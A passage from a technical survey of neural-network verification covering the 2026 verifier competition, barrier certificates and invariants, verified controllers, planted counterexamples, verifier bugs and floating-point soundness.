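| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 665.3 |

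SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as the winner but proved only 27% as many properties. It ran without a graphics processor, which explains some of the difference. Still, a standard attack evidently finds most of the violations that any tool finds, and the more elaborate methods are needed mainly for proofs. The gap in proofs was widest on a set of problems about classifying photographs into 100 categories, where both tools found 33 violations, but the winner proved 127 properties and SuperSimple proved none. The people who proposed these problems had already removed the images that basic CROWN could verify.

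The winner settled about 94% of the problems in the main track, but this is not an estimate of how often verification succeeds on networks in general. Proposers filter out easy problems, which lowers the figure, while participants vote on which problem sets to include and can tune their tools to each set, which raises it.

Vibecheck, which came second with 97% of the winner's score, was written largely by an AI system. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines several established techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new", and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. An older verifier from the same laboratory, nnenum, finished eleventh with a score of 489.3, though it ran without a graphics processor. Bak knows the field well and is one of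 the competition's organisers, so a beginner might not have managed the same, but Vibecheck's success suggests that programming a competitive verifier now takes much less work.

### Networks trained to be provable

Developers can also make proofs easier by changing how they train the network. Certified training computes bounds on the network's output over a whole region around each training example, whereas ordinary training uses only the output on the example itself. It then penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. The resulting network tends to have fewer unstable units and tighter bounds, but it is usually somewhat less accurate.

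Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each run checked whether the classifier labels the image correctly and keeps that label under any change of up to ε in each pixel value. Ladner and colleagues report the results, where "proved" means the share of all test images with a proof. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories.

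| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

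Of the 60,000 questions, 2,994 timed out without an answer. Together they took almost 35 days of computing time, even though the networks were trained to be easy to verify.

The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks, because they leave open whether an image is robust. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the true share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. These ranges overlap, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two. The verifier found violations for about 11% of the test images on each network, not counting images that the network misclassified even without a perturbation. The difference of almost six percentage points between the lower bounds may therefore reflect only how hard each network is to verify.

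Kaulen chose 60 of these questions, mostly slow ones, as a set for the competition. Eighteen had timed out at 1,000 seconds. With an average of six minutes per question, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and the next best tool 20. SuperSimple found 11 violations, as many as the winner, but no proofs.

### Inputs outside the region

A local-robustness proof covers every input in its region and no others. For the CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 2/255, brightening the whole photograph by 3/255, or about 1%, moves it outside the region. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel usually does too, because many pixel values change by more than 2/255. The network may still label these pictures correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

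A new photograph is almost never inside any of the regions that the verifier checked. But if new photographs come from the same source as the test images, the 66.04% figure implies that the verifier should be able to prove robustness for about two thirds of them. It would have to run again on each one, and without a correct label to check against, it could prove only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

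Some properties cover every pair of inputs. Katz and colleagues define global robustness using two copies of the same network with separate inputs. Whenever the inputs differ by at most δ, the corresponding outputs must differ by at most ε. The condition has to apply to the output scores rather than the labels, because any classifier with more than one label has a boundary between them, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. Some later definitions therefore allow the label to change where the network's confidence is low.

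Such a proof would not depend on chosen examples, but it takes much more computation because it doubles the number of units and no longer restricts the inputs to a small region. In 2017, Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks. The competition's specification language could not refer to two copies of a network until the 2026 edition introduced a new version.

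## Proofs that cover every future step

A robustness proof covers one pass through a network, and a bounded check covers a fixed number of steps. A cruise controller has to keep its distance however long the trip is, and a proof that stops at step 50 does not rule out a crash at step 51. A verifier can cover every step at once by looking for a set of states that no run can leave, instead of following runs.

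### Three conditions and an induction

A set of states I is an invariant if it meets three conditions:

1. Every starting state is in I.
2. Every step from a state in I leads to a state in I.
3. No bad state is in I.

By condition 1, the first state of any run is in I. If the state after n steps is in I, then by condition 2 the state after n + 1 steps is too. By induction, every state of every run is in I, and by condition 3 none of them is bad.

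Each condition involves at most one step, so a solver can check all three without unrolling a run. Induction then extends the result to all time without further computation.

Every safe system has an invariant, because the set of all states it can reach meets the conditions. But Ratschan (2017) points out in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* that this set depends on runs of unbounded length, so computing it may be no easier than solving the original problem. A useful invariant is usually a larger set with a short description.

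### The proof for version A

In version A of the small example, x starts between 0 and 0.5, each disturbance w is between 0 and 0.2, and the next state is 0.5x + 4·ReLU(x − 0.75) + w. The bad event is x exceeding 1. Let I be the set of states where x is at most 0.5.

1. Every starting value is at most 0.5.
2. If x is at most 0.5, the network outputs 0, so the next x is at most 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45.
3. No state in I is above 1.

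Version A is therefore safe forever. The states near 6/7 that defeated k-induction are outside this invariant, so the proof needs only one step.

The set "x is at most c" is an invariant for any cut-off c from 0.5 to 0.8. Above 0.8 it fails, since x = 0.82 with w = 0.2 leads to 0.89. With c = 0.5, the proof still works if w can be as large as 0.25, and with c = 0.75 it works up to 0.375. Beyond 0.375 no invariant works, because repeated maximum disturbances push x past 1. Version B's limit of 0.4 is slightly above this threshold.

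### Barrier certificates

In a system with several dimensions, a function is often the easiest way to describe a set. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is zero or negative inside the invariant and positive outside it. When time advances in steps, the conditions become:

B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s

B(s) > 0 for every bad state s

if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0 for every possible next state s′

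For version A, B(x) = x − 0.5 satisfies all three. (Many papers reverse the signs.)

Training and solving are often easier with a plain inequality than with an "if", so some tools use a stronger third condition. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, require the following for some fixed λ above 0 and at most 1:

B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ)·B(s) for every state s

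This implies the "if" version, because the right-hand side is never positive when B(s) ≤ 0. But it also restricts B at states outside the invariant, and some safe systems cannot satisfy that restriction.

In continuous time, the state follows a smooth path with velocity f(s), so it cannot leave the invariant without crossing the boundary, where B is zero. It is therefore enough to check the boundary:

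∇B(s) · f(s) < 0 whenever B(s) = 0

The left-hand side is the rate at which B changes along the path. The inequality must be strict unless B meets some further condition. For example, if x moves right at speed 1 and B(x) = x³, then B changes at rate 3x², which is 0 at x = 0, yet x still crosses the boundary. In discrete time, a step can jump over the boundary, so checking the inequality only on the boundary is not enough.

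Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, give an example in two dimensions. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the bad region is a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Their certificate amounts to a circle of radius 1 around the origin:

B(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² − 1

The starting states are inside this circle, and the nearest point of the bad disc is about 1.83 from the origin. For the third condition, Cao and colleagues prove that B falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. The proof doesn't require solving the system's equations, which contain a cosine and a cubic term.

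### Finding a certificate by attacking candidates

Engineers can sometimes guess a certificate. For systems with polynomial equations, older methods search for a polynomial certificate by numerical optimisation. A newer approach is to train a network to serve as B, called a neural certificate. This network is separate from any network that controls the system, and either can be used without the other.

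The usual training method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which alternates between a learner and a verifier:

1. Collect some starting states, some bad states and some ordinary states with their successors.
2. Train a candidate B until the conditions hold on this data. The loss measures how badly each condition fails. For a starting state s, for example, it includes max(0, B(s)).
3. Search the whole state space for a violation of a condition, such as a state with B(s) ≤ 0 and B(s′) > 0.
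4. If the search finds one, add it to the data and go back to step 2.
5. If a solver proves that there are none, stop. B is a certificate.

Reaching zero loss in step 2 proves nothing about states outside the data. The guarantee comes entirely from step 5.

Suppose that for version A the learner may propose only sets of the form "x is at most c". It first tries c = 1, which includes all the starting states and excludes all the bad ones. The verifier returns x = 0.9 with w = 0.1, which leads to 1.15. Since 1.15 is bad, 0.9 must be outside the set. The learner next tries c = 0.82, and the verifier returns the step from 0.82 to 0.89. So 0.82 must also be outside the set unless 0.89 is inside. The learner then tries c = 0.7. From any state in this set, the next state is at most 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55, so the verifier proves the condition and the loop ends.

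The learner can also be a language model rather than a network in training. Cao and colleagues have a language model write each certificate as a formula, along with a controller if the system needs one. Solvers and the proof assistant Lean then check the conditions, and the model receives any counterexample or failed proof before its next attempt. This method verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems (77%), compared with about 60% when the model had only one attempt and no feedback.

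*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) instead removes the separate verifier. Its method passes whole sets of states through the candidate certificate during training, in the same way that bound propagation passes ranges through a network. The loss covers every state in those sets, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

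### Which claim a counterexample refutes

Finding a violating run proves that the system is unsafe. The search in the loop above instead looks for a flaw in the candidate certificate. If it finds one, that candidate is wrong, but the system may still be safe.

The step from 0.82 to 0.89 refutes the candidate "x is at most 0.82", but not the system's safety, because neither state is bad and no run of version A reaches either. Refuting safety would require a run from a permitted start to a bad state.

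The loop can therefore prove safety but cannot disprove it. On version B it would reject every cut-off c, but even a thousand rejections would not prove version B unsafe, whereas the five-step run found earlier does. Getting an answer either way requires two searches, one for a violating run and one for a certificate.

The same distinction applies to Ren, Xue and colleagues' *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2026), where "falsification" means falsifying certificates. They study ReLU certificates for continuous-time systems, where the boundary condition poses a problem because a ReLU network has no gradient at the creases between its linear pieces. Earlier methods either assumed a value for the gradient there or used a condition stricter than necessary, so a candidate that failed their test might still have been valid.

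Ren and colleagues prove that the set is invariant if and only if, on each linear piece that the boundary properly passes through, the flow does not point outwards at any boundary point, using that piece's own slope. To find these pieces, their algorithm picks one point where the certificate is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the line segment between them until it reaches the boundary. It then moves from piece to neighbouring piece until it has covered the whole boundary.

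They tested 24 certificates for four systems, verifying 17 and refuting the other seven. The main earlier method could verify only five of the 24, and those five results hold only if an optimiser found the true optimum. The table shows some of the new results.

| Dimensions of the system | Hidden units in the certificate | Time | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4 seconds | valid |
| 2 | 64 + 64 | 3.6 minutes | valid |
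| 3 | 96 + 96 | 5.5 hours | valid |
| 4 | 24 + 24 | 6.3 hours | refuted |
| 6 | 8 + 8 | 5.8 minutes | valid |
| 6 | 12 + 12 | 8.6 hours | refuted |

For each of the four systems, at least two other networks were valid certificates, which proved the system safe. The seven refutations were therefore failures of training.

### Neural certificates for hardware

Digital circuits are a useful test of neural certificates because good conventional verifiers already exist for comparison. In this work, the proof contains a neural network but the circuit does not.

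In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) began with liveness. They trained a network on random runs to compute a whole number from the circuit's state that never rises and falls every time a certain kind of non-progress occurs. A number in a finite range cannot keep falling, so the non-progress must eventually stop. They then rounded the network's weights so that it used only integer arithmetic, and had a solver check both properties for a single step from every state. On 194 problems, with time budgets of up to five hours, the method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool.

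In later work on neural invariants, Giacobbe and colleagues extended the method to safety. The invariant is the set of states where a network's output is at or below a threshold, and the same output measures progress inside that set. They also replaced gradient descent with an optimisation solver that picks weights satisfying every example exactly. The loop starts with no data, so every example it learns from is a counterexample to an earlier candidate. The first candidates are linear, and the method adds a hidden unit only when no candidate of the current size fits the data.

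| Type of property | Tasks | Neural method | Best conventional tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 |
| Both combined | 209 | 172 | 154 |

The neural method had no advantage on tasks that required proving only safety. Two conventional tools solved all of them, while the neural method failed on 16, all from the same design. Most of these tasks were easy, since both the neural method and the fastest conventional tool finished within a second on 80% of them. The neural method did better when the proof also had to show progress, but Giacobbe and colleagues warn that the designs tested are textbook-level and industrial ones may behave differently.

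### Reusing a proof from control theory

Engineers had proved some machines safe for all future time before anyone added a neural network. These proofs often concern a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state and lets the controller choose among them. For a car following another, the envelope might always permit full braking but permit holding speed only if the gap is large enough. The proof shows that a car never hits the one ahead if its controller always stays within the envelope.

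VerSAILLE, a method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed, transfers such a proof to a network. The existing proof already comes with an invariant, so what remains to be shown is:

for every state in the invariant, the network's action is in the envelope

This question concerns a one-pass property, but proving that property is enough to show that the closed loop is safe, because the older proof already covers the physics and the passage of time. One-pass properties of a controller are not generally enough, as the ACAS Xu collisions showed.

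The question is still hard for an ordinary network verifier. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the envelopes have curved boundaries, and most verifiers accept only linear constraints. The team's second method, Mosaic, encloses each curve between straight lines and runs a linear verifier. If the verifier finds a possible counterexample, Mosaic finds the surrounding region where the network is linear and checks the original curved constraint there exactly.

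Their main test was a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 ReLU units, and a different network takes over depending on the previous advisory. The bad event is a near-collision, with the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For intruders in level flight, two of the eight networks passed, those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes.

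The other six were unsafe. Mosaic listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each in 3.7 to 5.5 hours, although the first counterexample sometimes appeared within three minutes. An action outside an envelope need not cause an accident, since the envelope may be stricter than necessary. But Teuber and colleagues show a case in which the network tells the pilot to climb, then reverses and orders a descent, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

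The two proofs have a narrow scope. They leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory, and the team found counterexamples for these two networks too when it tried intruders that were climbing or descending. In another test, a network that steered an airship through random gusts performed very well on average but was unsafe over large parts of its input space, because an unlikely sequence of gusts could make it fail.

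VerSAILLE requires an envelope that has already been proved safe. Teuber and colleagues, however, say the bottleneck for further case studies is the shortage of neural controllers that are actually safe for unlimited time.

### Bounds on probability

Some systems are not safe under every disturbance but fail only rarely. Zhi and colleagues built a tool, UniQQ, for neural controllers whose sensors are slightly noisy. It first looks for an ordinary barrier certificate. If it cannot find one, it trains a certificate of a different kind, which bounds the probability of a violation. This function B satisfies:

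B(s) ≥ 0 for every state s

B(s) ≥ 1 for every bad state s

the expected value of B(s′) is at most B(s), unless s is already bad

From a starting state s₀, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is then at most B(s₀). The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £2, cannot borrow and plays games that are at best fair. The chance of reaching £100 is at most 2%, however long the gambler plays.

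Often no useful bound of this kind exists. In version B with random disturbances, seven steps of near-maximum disturbances are enough to cause a violation from any safe state. Such a sequence is extremely unlikely in any particular seven steps, but a run that never ends will eventually include one, and so violate the requirement, with probability 1. In such cases UniQQ instead bounds the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps T. It allows the expected value of B to rise by up to c per step, which gives a bound of B(s₀) + cT. For example, if B(s₀) is 0.01 and c is 0.0001, the bound for 100 steps is 2%.

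Zhi and colleagues tested UniQQ on four standard control tasks, including a pole on a cart and a pendulum. Without noise, it proved all four safe. With more noise, the ordinary certificates failed, and simulation found real violations at the higher noise levels, such as 207 failed runs for the pole on a cart. The probability bounds contained the simulated failure rates. They were much tighter when the training loss also compared the candidate's bound with simulated results, which improved the lower bounds on safety by 47.5% on average.

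These bounds are proved, unlike the 3/n estimate from clean tests. But like that estimate, they cover only random noise from one specified distribution, not an adversary.

### Safe systems with no certificate of the chosen form

For two of the noisy tasks, UniQQ found no ordinary certificate even though simulation found no violations. It succeeded after switching to 2-inductive certificates, which apply k-induction to B and look two steps ahead. A failed search for a certificate may mean that training went badly or that no certificate of that kind exists.

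Version A is an example of the second case. It is safe, with an invariant that fits on one line, but no function at all satisfies the stronger condition B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ)·B(s) at every state. With no disturbance, x = 6/7 stays where it is, so the condition requires

B(6/7) ≤ (1 − λ)·B(6/7)

This forces B(6/7) to be zero or negative. With w = 0.2, the same state leads to about 1.057, which is bad, so B(1.057) must be positive. But the condition also requires B(1.057) to be at most (1 − λ)·B(6/7), which is not positive. No polynomial or network of any size can meet both requirements. Going back to the "if" version of the condition solves the problem, because 6/7 is outside the invariant and the condition no longer applies to it.

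A limit on the form of B can have the same effect. Suppose a system has six states, numbered 0 to 5, and never moves. The even states are starting states and the odd ones are bad. The system is safe, but B has to change sign five times between 0 and 5, and a polynomial of degree 4 can change sign at most four times. *Closure Certificates* (2023) proves that for every degree d there is a safe system with no polynomial barrier certificate of that degree. Its alternative is a function of two states that describes whether one can lead to the other. A linear function of this kind is enough for the systems in that proof, but searching over pairs of states takes more computation.

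In continuous time, a safe system may have no suitable B, even if B can be any continuous function of the state. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) describes one with smooth equations, where no such function meets any of the usual barrier conditions. Letting B depend on time as well solves the problem.

Ratschan's main theorem is more encouraging. If a system of differential equations is robustly safe, meaning that it stays safe when its equations change very slightly, then it has a barrier certificate. Engineers should want that margin anyway. With a disturbance limit of exactly 0.375, for example, the small example would be safe but not robustly safe, so nobody should rely on it. Even for a robustly safe system, the certificate may be too complicated to find or check.

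### More dimensions

A grid with 100 points along each dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six. Certificates have to hold at every point in between as well. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, ran into three difficulties as they added dimensions:

- Counterexamples become sparse, so they are harder to find, but a single one still invalidates the certificate.
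- Checking a candidate takes much longer. One fairly small network for a four-dimensional system took more than two hours.
- The certified region tends to shrink during training, and in some cases it disappeared.

The last problem arises because Yang and colleagues want to find out which states are safe to start from, so they have no fixed set of starting states. Without condition 1, the empty set qualifies as an invariant, because no step leaves it and it contains no bad state. Training on counterexamples pushes the network towards this useless answer, since removing a state from the region is an easy way to stop it being a counterexample. To counter this, they reward the network for including any state that satisfies the safety constraint and leads into the region in one step, since such a state is also safe.

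They also run a fast gradient-based search before the exact solver. The solver returns one counterexample at a time, while the search can find a whole batch, so the solver starts only when the search has almost stopped finding any. With these changes they produced verified certificates for all nine of their control tasks, which have two to six dimensions.

The nine tasks are now part of the yearly competition for network verifiers, under the name cersyve. Each problem combines the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one large network. Given a state, a single pass through this network computes the values needed to check that the state is safe and that the next state stays in the region. Ladner and colleagues note that, unlike most problems in the competition, these require a proof over the entire state space.

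Six dimensions are enough to describe a simplified vehicle but not a robot with many joints. Larger examples are still scarce. Of the 105 problems that Cao and colleagues assembled in 2026, 25 have five or more dimensions, and only seven of those came from the existing literature.

### The equations behind the proof

Condition 2 concerns every possible next state, so a certificate depends on some description of what can happen next. For a digital circuit, the design file gives that description exactly. For a car or an aircraft, somebody has to write equations for the physical world, and the proof covers only those equations.

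If the equations are unknown, engineers can estimate them from data. The method in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) builds a model from one recorded run of the system and searches for a k-inductive certificate for that model. The run has to be varied enough to reveal how the system responds, because the model could miss behaviour that the run never exercised. Yang and colleagues train a network to approximate the equations of motion, so a proof about that network applies to the original equations only if the approximation error is also bounded.

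One way to allow for such errors is to treat them as an extra disturbance and prove safety for a larger disturbance limit than anyone expects. In the small example, the invariant "x is at most 0.5" tolerates errors of up to 0.05 per step on top of the 0.2 that version A allows, while "x is at most 0.75" tolerates errors of up to 0.175. Both invariants prove the same requirement for version A, but the second proof would still hold if the model were much less accurate.

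## How far a certificate can be trusted

Computer programs produced the proofs in the last two sections, and those programs can have bugs. Replaying the witness exposes a false report of a violation. But when a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, the error comes to light only if somebody finds a witness the verifier missed, and people rely on verifiers most where searches have failed to find one.

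Zhou and colleagues recount a case from the 2023 competition for network verifiers. One set of problems concerned vision transformers, which are image classifiers with an architecture similar to a language model's. A verifier called Marabou reported that it had proved every property in the set, and no tool found a violation. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

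The vision-transformer set is still in use. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool called ACT reported in 2026 that all 200 properties in the set hold, while the next best tool proved 123 and nobody found a violation. The competition counted all 200 answers as correct, and they may be. But on a set of photograph classifiers ACT proved only 35 properties, while the leading tool proved 127, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The published results don't settle whether its extra proofs on the vision-transformer set are valid.

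### Planting violations in a network

To test verifiers on questions with known answers, Zhou and colleagues trained networks to contain violations that are hard to find. They did it in three steps:

1. Draw a random input of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and give it one of two labels at random.
2. Choose a second point near the edge of the permitted region around that input, and give it the other label. This is the planted counterexample.
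3. Train the network to get the planted point wrong while resisting projected gradient descent everywhere else in the region.

The two aims in step 3 conflict. If the network is very confident about the wrong label, the scores around the planted point slope towards it, and an attack can follow that slope. Zhou and colleagues therefore aimed for the wrong label to win by only about 0.01. They also found that training against the newest attack undid the network's resistance to earlier ones, so they trained against the 300 most recent attacks at once. When they trained against only the newest attack, no counterexample stayed hidden in any of the four settings they tried.

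Researchers planted 260 counterexamples in 26 small networks, then attacked each one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, for up to five million gradient steps in total, and with a second collection of attacks. The attacks failed to find 206 of these known violations. The pockets of wrong answers are tiny. In one network with 25 inputs, the permitted region extends 0.5 in each direction, but the nearest correctly labelled point is on average only 0.00026 from the planted one. A cube extending that far in each direction would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the region.

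Three of the four verifiers tested "proved" some false properties. In their worst configurations, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten false proofs, all for networks with an average-pooling layer. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29, for vision transformers and for a network with a smooth activation function. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither could run on vision transformers.

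The pooling error came from a library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and outputs the mean of each window. The window's width and the distance it moves each time are separate settings, but auto_LiRPA treated them as equal. When they differed, it computed bounds for the wrong layer and gave no warning. Both alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT use this library, so comparing their answers could not have exposed the mistake. The library's developers have since fixed it. Marabou's developers suspect a bug in how Marabou interacts with the Gurobi solver, but the cause is still unknown.

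A verifier can pass this benchmark and still have a serious bug. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT to test how large a bug had to be before the planted violations revealed it. When they shrank the computed bounds, the first false proof appeared only at a reduction of 26%. When they made the verifiers discard random cases during branch and bound, it appeared only at a loss of 38%. Smaller bugs probably went undetected because a damaged verifier often still fails to finish its proof and returns "unknown", as a sound one would.

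### Incorrect answers in the 2026 competition

Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer in the main track.

| Tool | Incorrect answers | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers (86), planted violations (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | logic puzzles (14) |
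| ACT | 10 | distorted handwritten digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | logic puzzles (1) |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | planted violations (1) |

Agate, an early prototype by David Shriver, accounts for 84% of the errors. Shriver reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its witnesses, so most of its errors were probably real violations reported with bad witnesses. The published counts combine false proofs with invalid or missing witnesses, so they do not show how many of the other 180 errors were false proofs. Errors were penalized so heavily that NeuralSAT's 86 errors on the sentence classifiers more than cancelled the points from its 963 correct answers there.

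A tool can also earn points for answers it hasn't proved. SobolBox samples the network, uses an optimiser to estimate the range of its outputs, and reports "holds" if that range contains no violation. Its description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited 204 of them because no other tool supplied a valid witness to the contrary.

Two of the problem sets exist mainly to catch such errors. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and the other, which is newer, contains 60 questions with planted violations. SuperSimple's standard attack, which finds most violations elsewhere, found none of the planted ones. Alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. Alpha-beta-CROWN's team proposed the set, but Vibecheck comes from another laboratory, so the best tools can evidently now find many of these violations. Zhou and colleagues expected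 this and recommend retraining the networks whenever a stronger attack appears.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Even a verifier without bugs normally proves a property of an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵, it can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again.

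Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer adds 512 ones and 2²⁴, and then subtracts 2²⁴. If it adds the ones first, it gets 512, the correct answer. If it starts with 2²⁴, rounding removes each 1 in turn and the answer is 0. Programmers rarely control this order, which depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next.

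*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Interval arithmetic that rounds its limits outwards is theoretically sound. The paper proves that it is also practically sound when the verifier and the deployed network use the same precision, rounding and order of operations. If the order differs, the deployed network's output can fall outside the bounds. The paper conjectures that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard, so covering all orders is probably impractical.

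Someone could exploit this gap deliberately. The paper's experiments use a classifier of handwritten digits with a hidden switch, a sum like the one above. One value has no effect on the classifier, and another makes it give wrong answers. On the same graphics processor with the same library, one version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly when it handled ten images at a time and 0.11% when it handled one at a time.

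The paper then ran eight supposedly sound verifiers on these networks. All eight caught the easiest switch, but each missed a switch that depended on precision. They also all missed the sum with 512 ones, though it did not flip in any of the eight computing environments the paper tried. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the deployed network doesn't compute exactly.

An attacker has to build such a switch, so it says little about ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied both kinds. This form of certification computes a number L, which limits how fast the lead of the winning label over another label can shrink as the input moves. An answer cannot change within a distance ε if, for every other label,

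lead at x > L·ε

For example, with a lead of 2 and L = 5, the label is safe for distances below 0.4. Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. It computes L and checks this inequality in exact fractions, and it has a machine-checked proof of soundness.

The certifier still issued false certificates. For each of three image classifiers, Murray collected 30 pairs of inputs that the network labels differently even though the certifier had guaranteed the same label. These guarantees covered only tiny distances, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3 for these networks, a search through ordinary test images found no false certificates. This is reassuring for honestly trained networks, but it depends on their rounding errors being tiny, which the certifier never checks.

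Murray then changed the digit classifier's weights to add a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, and L stays the same. In single precision, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the output layer picks up large rounding errors that the subtraction does not remove. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network labels differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates on a second classifier and 370 on a third. These are minimum counts, since the search may have missed some.

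The remedy is to demand a larger lead:

lead at x > L·ε + D

Here D limits how much rounding can affect the comparison anywhere in the region. Murray's certifier computes such a limit and rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It rejected few valid ones except on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where measuring the network before deployment recovered most of those lost. GPUPoly, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the same networks in single precision, so a careful bound on the rounding error is worth computing.

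### Witnesses near the boundary

Rounding can also make a witness doubtful. Suppose a property requires h(x) > 0 and a tool reports an input where it computed h as −0.00003. Another library might add the same numbers in a different order and get 0.00002.

Earlier competitions accepted a witness if it fell outside the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem being solved. If x may go up to 1 and the first violation is at 1.00005, one tool can prove the property while another returns a witness just outside the allowed range, and both answers count as correct.

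Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the region. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program and compare the output with the specification:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the witness is correct, and any tool that reported "holds" receives a penalty.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its witness does not count against tools that reported "holds".
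- Anything else is incorrect.

In the second case, opposite answers can both earn points. The organisers acknowledge that their standard program also rounds, so a borderline verdict is reproducible but may not hold for the network evaluated in exact arithmetic. For a system already in use, the best reference is the deployed software. If it produces the forbidden output, the violation is real, even if exact arithmetic would have given a different result.

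### Proofs that a second program can check

Planted violations and disagreements between tools expose only some false proofs. A more direct remedy is to have the verifier write out its proof in enough detail for a second, much simpler program to check. If a bug in the verifier produces a faulty proof, the checker rejects it.

A branch-and-bound proof is a tree. The root is the original question, each split creates two branches, and each leaf is a case that needs no further splitting. The checker must confirm that the two branches of every split cover all possibilities and that no leaf contains a violation.

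At a leaf, the remaining conditions are linear inequalities. If they have no common solution, Farkas's lemma guarantees that multiplying them by some set of non-negative numbers and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves a contradiction, such as 0.1 ≤ 0. The list of multipliers is the leaf's certificate.

The function g from the section on one-pass proofs makes a small example:

g(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

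The property is that g(x) is always positive, and the proof splits at x = 0. In the leaf where x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x. Call the second unit's output b. A violation would have to satisfy three inequalities:

0.6 − x + 2b ≤ 0 (g is not positive)

−b ≤ 0 (a ReLU never outputs a negative number)

x − 0.5 − b ≤ 0 (a ReLU's output is never below its input)

The three multipliers are all 1. Adding the left-hand sides cancels both x and b and leaves 0.1 ≤ 0, which is false, so this leaf contains no violation. In the other leaf the first unit outputs 0, and a violation would need 0.6 + 2b ≤ 0 and −b ≤ 0. Multipliers of 1 and 2 give 0.6 ≤ 0, which is also false. Both leaves are closed, and together they cover every x.

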